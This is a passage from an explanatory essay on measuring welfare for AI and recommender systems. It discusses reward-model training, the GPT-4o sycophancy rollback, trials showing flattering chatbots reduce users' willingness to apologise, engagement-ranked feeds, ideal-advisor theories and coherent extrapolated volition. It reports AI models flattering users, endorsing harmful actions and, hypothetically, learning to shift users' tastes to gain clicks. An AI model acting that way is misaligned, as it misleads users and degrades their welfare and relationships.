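Suppose a man writes that he suspected his girlfriend of cheating and read her messages. Answer A tells him that his worry was understandable, and answer B tells him to admit what he did and apologise. If 73 percent of raters prefer A, the reward model learns to score it about 1 point higher than B, and the fifth step makes answers like A more common. The girlfriend has no say in this, although Bentham's procedure would count her pleasures and pains too.

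The size of the reward also depends on how consistently raters choose one answer over another, which has little to do with how much good the answer does. If 99 percent of raters prefer an answer without spelling mistakes, the formula puts it 4.6 points ahead. If 55 percent prefer an answer that tells someone to see a doctor about a lump, the formula puts it only 0.2 points ahead, though that advice may matter far more than correct spelling.

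Human comparisons are expensive, so developers also use language models as substitutes for raters, which may introduce a further error. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.17 million answers from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and asked language models to write answers aimed at different levels of engagement. When asked for more engaging answers, the models added evidence and step-by-step justification. The answers that real users voted for stood out more for their emotion and memorable expression. The study tested the models' writing rather than their judgement, but a model that misjudges what people like could also be a poor substitute for a rater.

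### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

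OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a balanced answer scores 3 on the main signal and 1 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 2 on the main signal and 3 on the thumbs signal.

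| Weights (main signal, thumbs signal) | Balanced answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

With the first weights, training favours the balanced answer. With the second, it favours the flattering one, even though neither answer has changed.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and chose to trust the users' ratings. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases when its testers' judgement warranted it, even if users' ratings looked good. That gives a small panel of experienced judges some power to overrule popular approval, much as Mill wanted, although these judges work for the company whose product they assess.

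The account comes only from OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures from the user tests. The update included several changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that "including thumbs up data at all is risky". OpenAI didn't go that far. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

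### Flattery and quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models flattered users, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average. Given statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the action 47 percent of the time. Newer models may do better or worse.

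The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants who got the flattering version of the chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined conflicts, the reduction in willingness was 21 to 28 percent.

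Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a letter to the other person. Three quarters of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read a flattering one.

People still rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the system more, and were about 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Training on these ratings would therefore produce more of the behaviour that made participants less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues added an experiment to the original version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), in which half the participants believed that a person had written the reply. They trusted it more than the others did, but flattery affected both groups equally.

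An important weakness of the experiments is that they compared a flattering system with one that disapproved of what the user had done, so criticism may explain part of the gap between the groups. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as support. The experiments also measured intentions and letters, not whether anyone made up with a friend. And apologising isn't always good for the person who does it, so being less willing to apologise doesn't necessarily mean lower welfare.

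*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed some of these problems. The study randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

People with the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations than people with the neutral one, and found the conversations more helpful. But by the end they were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70), even though they spent as much time with other people. This seems to be because they compared people with the chatbot. Participants with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by people than by the machine, by 0.56 points, but with the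 flattering one the gap was only 0.13. The flattered group also became more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot, relative to friends and family.

These effects are small, and the measure of social satisfaction was exploratory, so another team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on it. If the result holds, it is a clear case of a rating that misses most of the effect on the user's welfare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering chatbot adds 3 units of pleasure to each of ten conversations but takes 0.2 units from each of 200 conversations with friends. The developer sees the 30 units the user gains in the app but not the 40 lost outside it.

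In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Letting users pick their own chatbot would respect these preferences, but more than half would pick the one linked to lower satisfaction with other people in the three-week trial.

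### Advice that people follow

Following advice shows more commitment than pressing a button, so it might be a better sign that the advice did some good. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested this with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. A control group talked to it about hobbies.

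Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice. More than 60 percent did so even when the advice had serious consequences. In the control group, where advice about hobbies also came up, the figure was 59.5 percent.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires, such as those on mood, anxiety and depression, into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, the two groups did not differ reliably.

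Participants whose model had information about them followed its advice slightly more often than those whose model had none (77.7 percent of the time compared with 73.6) and had slightly better scores at the follow-up. They still did no better than the people who had talked about hobbies.

Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it. This was also true in the control group, so people who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had.

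The trial shows that people can follow advice at a high rate without getting any extra benefit. The advice may still have helped, because everyone talked to a chatbot and the trial couldn't measure how they would have felt without one. One conversation may also be too little to change how someone's life goes. Some good advice, such as getting a worrying symptom checked, might take years to help and make a person more anxious in the meantime.

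*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, but only 439 of them took a second survey about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but they did not assign companions at random, and people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the characters for comfort.

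### Protests over a model that people liked

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most users, and many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April version of GPT-4o, but many people valued the warmth of the version that GPT-5 replaced. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai concluded that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a protest about users' rights.

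The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write under a protest hashtag are hardly typical users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger sample, with roughly 57,000 posts that researchers could classify. About 30 percent concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in the company, and almost 10 percent concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. This sample also consists of protesters, but it suggests that the complaint about rights was not limited to a few early accounts.

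OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model after all because newer models offered similar warmth and only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The #keep4o movement called this a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Some users were making replacements, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026). The model left ChatGPT on 13 February, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, although developers could still build products with it.

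Even a tenth of a percent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would be half a million people. A planner who adds up preferences needs to know how strongly those people wanted the model, which usage figures don't measure. The protesters' posts are better evidence of this, but protesters have a reason to exaggerate.

On a theory that counts stated preferences, losing the model made the protesters worse off. The trials of flattering chatbots raise the possibility that some protesters were better off without it, but no one in those trials lost a companion they had relied on for months. Taking a companion away may do more harm than never offering one. A company that overrules its users for their own good needs evidence about people who already rely on the model.

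### Feeds ranked by engagement and by stated preference

Companies that run feeds can rank posts by different proxies, such as what people are likely to react to or what they say they want to see. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared these two with 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the posts and asked the user how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

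The table shows how the algorithm's posts differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary, so 0.2 is a small difference.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Anxiety felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Sadness felt by the reader | +0.09 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
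| Wanting to see such posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

When asked, users barely preferred this algorithm's posts, and they liked its political posts less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. But Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, so a planner who goes by behaviour would conclude that users prefer it.

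The algorithm made readers both happier and angrier. The researchers had expected it to make them happier and less angry, because they assumed that good feelings bring people back. A hedonist can't calculate the net effect from the table, because a standard deviation of happiness and a standard deviation of anger are different amounts of feeling. Someone would have to decide how much happiness makes up for a given amount of anger.

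Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same posts, about twenty per user, sorted by whether the user wanted to see more like them. Compared with the algorithm's feed, it contained less anger and left readers happier. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer posts from people on the other side of politics. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

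When users wanted several posts equally, the researchers had chosen among them at random. In another version, they favoured posts without hostility towards political opponents. This greatly reduced such hostility without showing users more posts from their own side. Users' stated preferences still always came first, but the rule had a large effect because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, which made ties common. With a finer scale, there would be fewer ties and the rule would have a smaller effect.

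The third feed was exploratory, and about half of its posts came from the algorithm it was supposed to improve on. A company could choose from a far larger pool, which might include polite posts from the other side that users would welcome. Participants also rated the posts one by one in a survey, which is not how people read a feed.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in data from autumn 2024, after Twitter had become X. The researchers asked 715 American users about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' values tended to match those in posts from accounts they followed (an average correlation of 0.30) but to conflict with those in the kinds of post the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The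 mismatch was stronger for Democrats, and in a second round of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Replies may explain part of this. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did, perhaps because people reply to posts they disagree with. According to figures Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a post with a 2 percent chance of a reply outranks one with a 50 percent chance of a like, since 0.02 × 27 is 0.54. This explanation is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues analysed only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and didn't test it experimentally.

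### Systems that can change what people approve of

A feed might also change what people want, like the optimiser that makes a musician want to count grass. Suppose a woman has a 30 percent chance of clicking on any post about music and, at first, a 20 percent chance of clicking on an angry post. Each angry post she sees raises her chance of clicking on the next one by 1 percentage point, up to 60 percent.

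A system that always maximises the chance of the next click shows her music and gets about 30 clicks from 100 posts. A system that maximises total clicks shows her only angry posts. It gets about 16 clicks from the first 40 and 36 from the remaining 60, or 52 in all. The second system can learn by trial and error that showing her angry posts leads to more clicks later, without anyone programming it to change her tastes.

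The example also complicates OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would penalise flattery that people come to regret. It would also reward a system for making people easier to satisfy, since satisfied users give the same rating whether the system has served them better or they have become easier to satisfy.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites recommendation-system research from 2021 and 2022 on how personalised systems can shape users' preferences and values over time instead of adapting to them. Its own study followed 992 people who discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some used a chatbot that had a record of earlier conversations, some used one that had their answers to a long questionnaire, and some used one that had no information about them. How competent,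 useful and close the AI seemed to people depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. The study also found that seeking advice from AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek it from other people.

So approval partly reflects how long someone has used a system, and a planner who treats each day's rating as a measure of that day's service will misread it. The three-week trial of flattering chatbots showed a similar shift in whom people wanted to ask for advice. Feeds also affect whom people choose to follow. Milli and colleagues point out that users tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so even the chronological feed partly reflects the algorithm's earlier selections.

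In these trials, researchers fixed the chatbots' behaviour in advance and measured how people changed. They didn't let a system keep learning from people's ratings, as the one in the example does, to see whether it would find ways of changing people that raised its score. The trials do establish one part of the example, that using these products can change what people say they want. Whether a particular company's training would lead a system to exploit this depends on how far into the future its rewards extend and how much it can learn about each user.

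### Better measures and perfect ones

A hedonist can deny that most of these failures count against hedonism, because nobody was maximising pleasure. Bentham would have told OpenAI to count the later effects of an answer as well as the first reaction, and to count the effects on the other person in the quarrel. Anderson and colleagues explain why developers rarely do this. The benefits of good advice arrive late, depend on many other things and usually go unrecorded, whereas a thumbs-up arrives at once. Developers therefore train on the more plentiful signal. Anderson and colleagues propose an optional well-being mode using slower measures, such as regret and progress towards goals.

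Replacing approval with a question about pleasure wouldn't be enough. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt better straight after talking to the flattering chatbot, so a developer who asked "How do you feel?" at the end of each conversation would also have rewarded flattery. The developer would have had to ask again later, and ask about other parts of people's lives. Milli and colleagues did ask about feelings, but they couldn't have combined the answers into a single total without deciding how much happiness offsets a given amount of anger.

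Slower and broader measures can work as tests. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), researchers randomly gave some students access to Flourish, an app designed to support well-being, and found from questionnaires that it helped them maintain positive feelings such as calm. Training a system to maximise questionnaire scores would be riskier, since it might learn to make people give higher scores without making them feel better.

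The failures of thumbs-up buttons and feeds are all problems of measurement. The argument that a plain sum favours simple beings assumes that the planner has solved these problems, so the failures don't count for or against it.

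## Deferring to what people would want after deliberation

Even a perfect measure of approval would record only what people want now, and people often want things because they are misinformed. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on the website LessWrong, gives the example of someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. A planner who counts stated preferences would hand over the glass, but one who counts deliberated preferences would ask what the person would want after getting the relevant information and experience and thinking it over, as Baber did for the women in Andhra Pradesh.

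The planner then corrects people's present preferences by working out what they would want with added facts, vivid experience, time or other people's arguments. In the bleach example, one fact is enough to correct the preference. A choice between two careers might need years of experience, and someone has to decide how much to add.

### Rawls, Brandt and Railton

Sidgwick considered defining a man's future good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. Rawls turned this into a procedure for choosing a plan of life, which he called deliberative rationality. A person reviews her possible plans in the light of all the relevant facts, imagines "what it would be like to carry out these plans", and chooses the one that best achieves her more fundamental desires. Her good is the plan she would reach by doing this. Rawls didn't expect anyone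 to finish the review, and thought real people should stop when further thought was unlikely to improve the plan enough to justify the effort.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt described a way to test individual desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings to mind the available information that bears on a desire, as vividly as possible and at moments when it could make a difference. Brandt counted the desire as rational if it survived this process and irrational if it faded. For example, a man who was bitten by a dog as a child may refuse to visit friends who own one. If he pictures often enough how rarely dogs bite, his aversion may fade. If it never does, it counts as rational, even if other people find it odd. Brandt wanted the process to work through facts and logic alone, so nobody may praise the man,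 reward him or appeal to his values during it.

Both versions have trouble with desires that exist only because a person lacks information. Someone who wants to see a film benefits from looking up when it starts, but a fully informed version of this person already knows the time and so doesn't want to look it up. Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this by making the informed self an adviser. A person's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The informed self would therefore want the actual self, who doesn't know when the film starts, to want to look it up.

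Harsanyi belongs in this group too, because he took a person's own preferences to be those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned as carefully as possible.

The deliberation is imaginary in all these versions except Brandt's, and even Brandt's therapy would rarely be complete. A planner using any of them therefore has to predict what the informed person would say, or organise a real discussion and hope that it reaches a similar conclusion.

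### Why correct desires at all

If something is good for a person because she wants it, it isn't obvious why a planner should correct what she wants. The philosopher David Enoch pressed this point in 2005 by comparing desires to a watch's readings. People repair a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, every reading would be right and nobody would have a reason to repair the watch. Enoch concluded that correcting desires makes sense only if they are evidence of something that is good for people whether or not they want it. A planner who accepted this would need a theory of those goods, and deliberation would be just one way of detecting them.

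Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies with an example about ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a careful tester would vary the order of the samples and clean the person's palate before each one, so that toothpaste didn't spoil the first taste. The tester does this to give the person an accurate idea of what each flavour is like, and doesn't have to believe that one flavour is best regardless of what people think of it.

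This seems a good answer, but it limits what the filter can add. Sobel's reason justifies adding information about what an option would be like, but not making the person kinder, calmer or more cultivated. A planner who adds any of those needs another justification.

### Whether anyone could compare whole lives

Sobel had earlier been one of the filter's main critics, arguing in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach is unworkable. gwern's LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument, which depends on the claims that people can evaluate some lives only by living them and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another as she otherwise would have.

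Suppose a woman is choosing between a convent and a touring band, and an informed version of her lives each possible life in turn. After ten years with the band, the silence of the convent won't feel as it would have if she had gone there at twenty, so her informed self hasn't learned what the convent would be like for the actual woman. The order of the lives can also change the verdict, and ten lives can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

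Sobel's alternative is to make her forget each life before she begins the next, then give back all the memories at the end. Each life then feels as it should. But once she remembers them all and has to choose, she is unlike any of the people who lived them, so she may judge them badly. Sobel adds that the experience might drive her mad. She might also compare an ordinary life with one that has her enormous knowledge, and decide that her actual self would be better off dead.

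Defenders have mostly replied that Sobel asks for too much precision. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis gwern summarises, proposes that the informed self compare lives two at a time and use points to settle ties and cycles. The resulting ranking would be rough, as people's rankings of ice cream are. Anton Tupa thinks a person can know what a life is like without taking on the outlook of the person living it. The post itself argues that no moral theory could meet a requirement that its judge never make a mistake.

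These replies work better for a planner than for a philosopher who wants a definition. The essay on ideal advisers points out that a method for finding out what is good for people only has to be reasonably accurate. But if the informed self's choice is what makes a life good for someone, there is no separate fact against which to check that choice, and the definition gives no answer where informed selves disagree. A reader of gwern's post suggests that when some informed selves would recommend one life and some the other, neither life is better. That is a sensible answer for the woman considering two careers, but a planner who adds up welfare needs a number for each life, and this answer doesn't provide one.

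Versions of one person at different ages may also disagree. The essay adapts Bostrom's suggestion of a parliament. A computer simulates many versions of someone, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and they vote and make trades. No member has to live every life, so nobody needs to forget anything, but this also means that no member can compare every life. And if most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, most members chosen at random would be mad.

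Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has proposed a filter of this kind, replied to Sobel in a comment under the essay. He wrote that a version of him addicted to heroin would recommend heroin, and that he doesn't want that recommendation to count. He would rather judge the possible experiences by his present values than give each future self's urges equal force. He also suspected that the verdict "better off dead" comes from people's known tendency to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, a bias the extrapolation would have to remove anyway. His heroin rule protects people from the addictive drug in Parfit's example, but it also gives the present self a veto, and the student who has never heard of Sanskrit may reject Sanskrit on the basis of their present values.

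### The informed self as a stranger

Connie Rosati accepted for the sake of argument that a fully informed self could exist, and asked why the actual person should listen to it. Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes her argument. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults and has little empathy. Her informed self would need empathy to understand how this hurts them, and so would want her to be gentler. But without that empathy, the woman herself may have no more reason to care about this advice than someone who hates chocolate has to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it. Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what she can care about.

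Rosati then argues that the informed self may be impossible. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness, it would have to change its personality so completely that it would have no settled character left on which to base a preference between them.

Norlin thinks Rosati hasn't shown that a fully informed person is impossible, and suggests giving each person only what she is capable of knowing instead of everything there is to know. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counts a person's ideals among her motives. If the blunt woman would like to be a better friend, the advice already connects with something she cares about. Sarch (2010) rejects Rosati's starting point and argues that something can be good for a person even if she can't care about it.

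Sarch's reply leads away from preference theory, because it lets things benefit people regardless of what they want. Norlin's reply keeps the theory but corrects people's preferences least when they are least able to take in new information. A planner who followed it would treat the blunt woman's bluntness as good for her because she can't imagine its effects.

### Who ends up doing the ranking

Sobel traces the whole tradition to Mill's competent judges, but the filter makes a large change to Mill's approach. Mill's panel decides which pleasures are better for everybody, whereas under the filter each person judges their own life. Rawls's grass-counter may learn about every other pastime and still want to count grass. Neither the planner nor the theory gives poetry more weight than push-pin.

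A planner can bring the ranking back by choosing what people learn before their preferences are counted. In the town that could pay for one evening's entertainment, a thousand push-pin players at 2 units each outweighed a hundred poetry lovers at 10. Suppose the planner first offers everyone a year of poetry classes, and 200 of the push-pin players come to prefer poetry and get 10 units from it. Poetry now wins by 3,000 to 1,600. If the planner had offered classes in push-pin strategy instead, some of the poetry lovers might have switched. Full information would require every possible course, which no town can afford, so whoever picks the curriculum strongly influences which satisfactions people come to want.

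The filter also doesn't stop simple beings from dominating a plain sum, because deliberation corrects mistakes and a simple preference need not involve any. A program could be designed to want there to be at least fourteen stars, and to want the same after reading every book in the world. Its preference would pass the filter, and fulfilling it would take almost no resources.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

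A planner could avoid this by dropping the sum and asking people what they would want the planner to do. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this as the aim of a very powerful AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He defined humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up farther together. The AI would model people's minds, predict how their wishes would develop under these conditions, and act where the wishes agreed.

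His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition is to have box B. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it would protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. Here the filter changes Fred's character, which Sobel's defence wouldn't justify, but it does so because Fred wants to change.

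Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust a prediction:

- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
- Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

Agreement between people depends on how strong and clear their preferences are, as well as on how many people hold them. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but he wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60 percent. If each person in the first group had a weight of 0.9 for strength and clarity, and each person in the second had a weight of 0.1, the smaller group would win by 9 to 6. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80 percent chance that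 people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should stop people from destroying cheesecakes but shouldn't fill their lives with them.

Nobody has tested whether people's wishes would agree after deliberation. Yudkowsky hoped they would, because he thought that many quarrels rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, and that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. In his example, Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, but Gandhi loved everyone. He accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, in which case the AI should shut down safely rather than force a result. He also took seriously the possibility that four fifths of people would turn out selfish and vote to exclude the rest. As a safeguard, he proposed a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and stop the machine, but not edit it. Arbital's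 *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, suggests that nearly everyone might agree on some things, such as not wanting to be turned into paperclips, but that people might never agree on others, such as the best pizza toppings.

If Yudkowsky's AI worked, an engineer couldn't take it over by building a million programs that want fourteen stars, because Yudkowsky would begin with the humans alive at the time, and they would decide whether later minds count. He also guessed that people would want the AI to give emergency help and keep their options open, not to maximise anything. Humans might still choose to fill the world with happy simple beings if Huemer's arguments convinced them. But they would rank a human life against an oyster's themselves, and nothing in the proposal indicates how.

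### Beings who cannot deliberate

A reader of the essay on ideal advisers asked why the extrapolation should cover only humans, rather than a narrower group or all mammals. One possible answer is that only humans are known to deliberate in the required sense. But infants can't do this, and some people with dementia no longer can.

For small corrections this hardly matters. If a pig heads for a trough of spoiled feed when the next one has fresh feed, a farmer can give it the fresh feed for the same reason that Fred should get box B. This becomes a problem when the filter adds enough understanding to compare whole lives. A pig that could weigh a life in the forest against a life in a sty would have a concept of the future, and probably many interests that pigs don't have. Rosati's worry about strangers is much more serious for the pig than for the blunt woman, who could at least follow the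 advice.

Yudkowsky argued that extrapolating a six-month-old's own wishes might not produce an adult, because the plan that a baby should grow up comes from its genes and its parents rather than its own mind. He feared that an AI serving each individual's volition might turn babies into strange "super-infants". He preferred to let humanity's combined volition decide their future, as well as whether chimpanzees get citizenship. He admitted that a later civilisation might call this tyranny.

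For children, a planner can consider what the adults they will probably become would want, and for a person with dementia, what they wanted before. Neither is possible for a pig or a simple being. The planner could count their satisfaction as it is, leave it out, or let humans speak for them. In the budget example, adding up satisfaction as it is leads to a thousand simple beings and no humans. If only deliberated preferences count, the same budget goes to ten humans. If humans speak for the simple beings, the result depends on what the humans think of them. So the result depends on how the planner treats beings who can't deliberate, and the planner has to decide this before any deliberation begins.

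### Agreement drafted by a machine

Some designers have tried real deliberation between ordinary people, with AI in an organising role. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system at Google DeepMind and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round on one question took about 15 minutes:

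1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them.
3. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and showed the group the leading statements.
4. The members ranked these, criticised the winner in writing, and ranked a set of revised statements.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each a mediator, who received some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators weren't professionals. Their statements were also shorter on average (105 words against 126), but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.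 In three other sets of groups, between 64 and 68 percent preferred the revised statement to the original.

People can like the same statement without holding the same view if the statement is vague enough, so the researchers also asked people for their positions before and after. They measured agreement as the gap between the percentage who agreed with a proposal and the percentage who disagreed. Members of a group moved closer together after using the machine, but not after only reading one another's opinions. In a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the UK population, separate groups also tended to move in the same direction on controversial issues, and the researchers found that bias in the AI didn't explain this.

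This is some of the best evidence of convergence, but one person can change the measure of agreement a lot. If a group of five splits three to two, its agreement is 20 points, and one more person joining the majority raises it to 60. Support for the majority's position also grew, so some people may have switched because they saw they were outnumbered. The participants received opinions and criticisms, not a course of facts or new experiences, so the experiments tested much less than Rawls or Railton had in mind. The researchers also cite earlier studies of citizens' assemblies, in which deliberation sometimes brought opinions together and sometimes drove them apart.

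The machine still has to combine people's preferences. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an earlier version of the system used numerical scores and tried several ways of combining them, from weighing everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. The later version uses rankings, which avoids comparing how strongly people feel and makes exaggeration less useful. Its voting rule also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, but it wouldn't protect the group against copied voters, which an engineer could produce with digital minds.

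The system's first statements weighted minority opinions roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, and its statements after the critiques gave those opinions more weight. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the findings as statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

When people deliberate about an actual objective, they may not want a single score. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* recounts how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old rules were based on time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. Patients, doctors and advocates objected that this could be unfair to older people and ignored medical urgency. The process took twenty years and produced an algorithm that weighs ten variables, which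 both doctors and patient groups praised.

### Asking which value is wiser

A group that has to agree on something often agrees on very little. For example, when an earlier project asked the public for principles to guide an AI, one popular answer was that it should always do the right thing. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, looked for more specific answers. They asked 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics, how a chatbot should respond to one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion.

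A chatbot asked each person what they pay attention to when they make similar choices themselves. Someone who began with a slogan like "abortion is murder" might end up talking about helping the girl find people with more life experience. The system turned this into a card describing a value. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 85 values.

GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which a person moves from acting on one value to acting on another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers counted the new value as wiser if it made clear what had really mattered about the old one, or balanced the old one with something else that mattered. Where a majority said the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. They called the resulting network a moral graph, and it had 100 arrows.

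The researchers found the top values with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A value gains more from improving on a highly ranked value than on a low-ranked one. Suppose people find A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, and each value gets 1 point plus 85 percent of the score of any value it improves on. Then B has 1 point, A has 1.85 and D has about 2.57, even if nobody compared D with B. In the abortion case, a value called "informed autonomy" rose to the top under PageRank, although nobody had given the system data on which participants had relevant experience. The value came from a woman who had considered an abortion herself, and it slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes.

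This method openly ranks kinds of consideration, and the participants do the ranking. It resembles Mill's test, but participants need not have lived by both values, since a story replaces the experience. If Sobel was right that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, relying on a story is a serious weakness, but it lets 500 people finish the process in about 15 minutes each.

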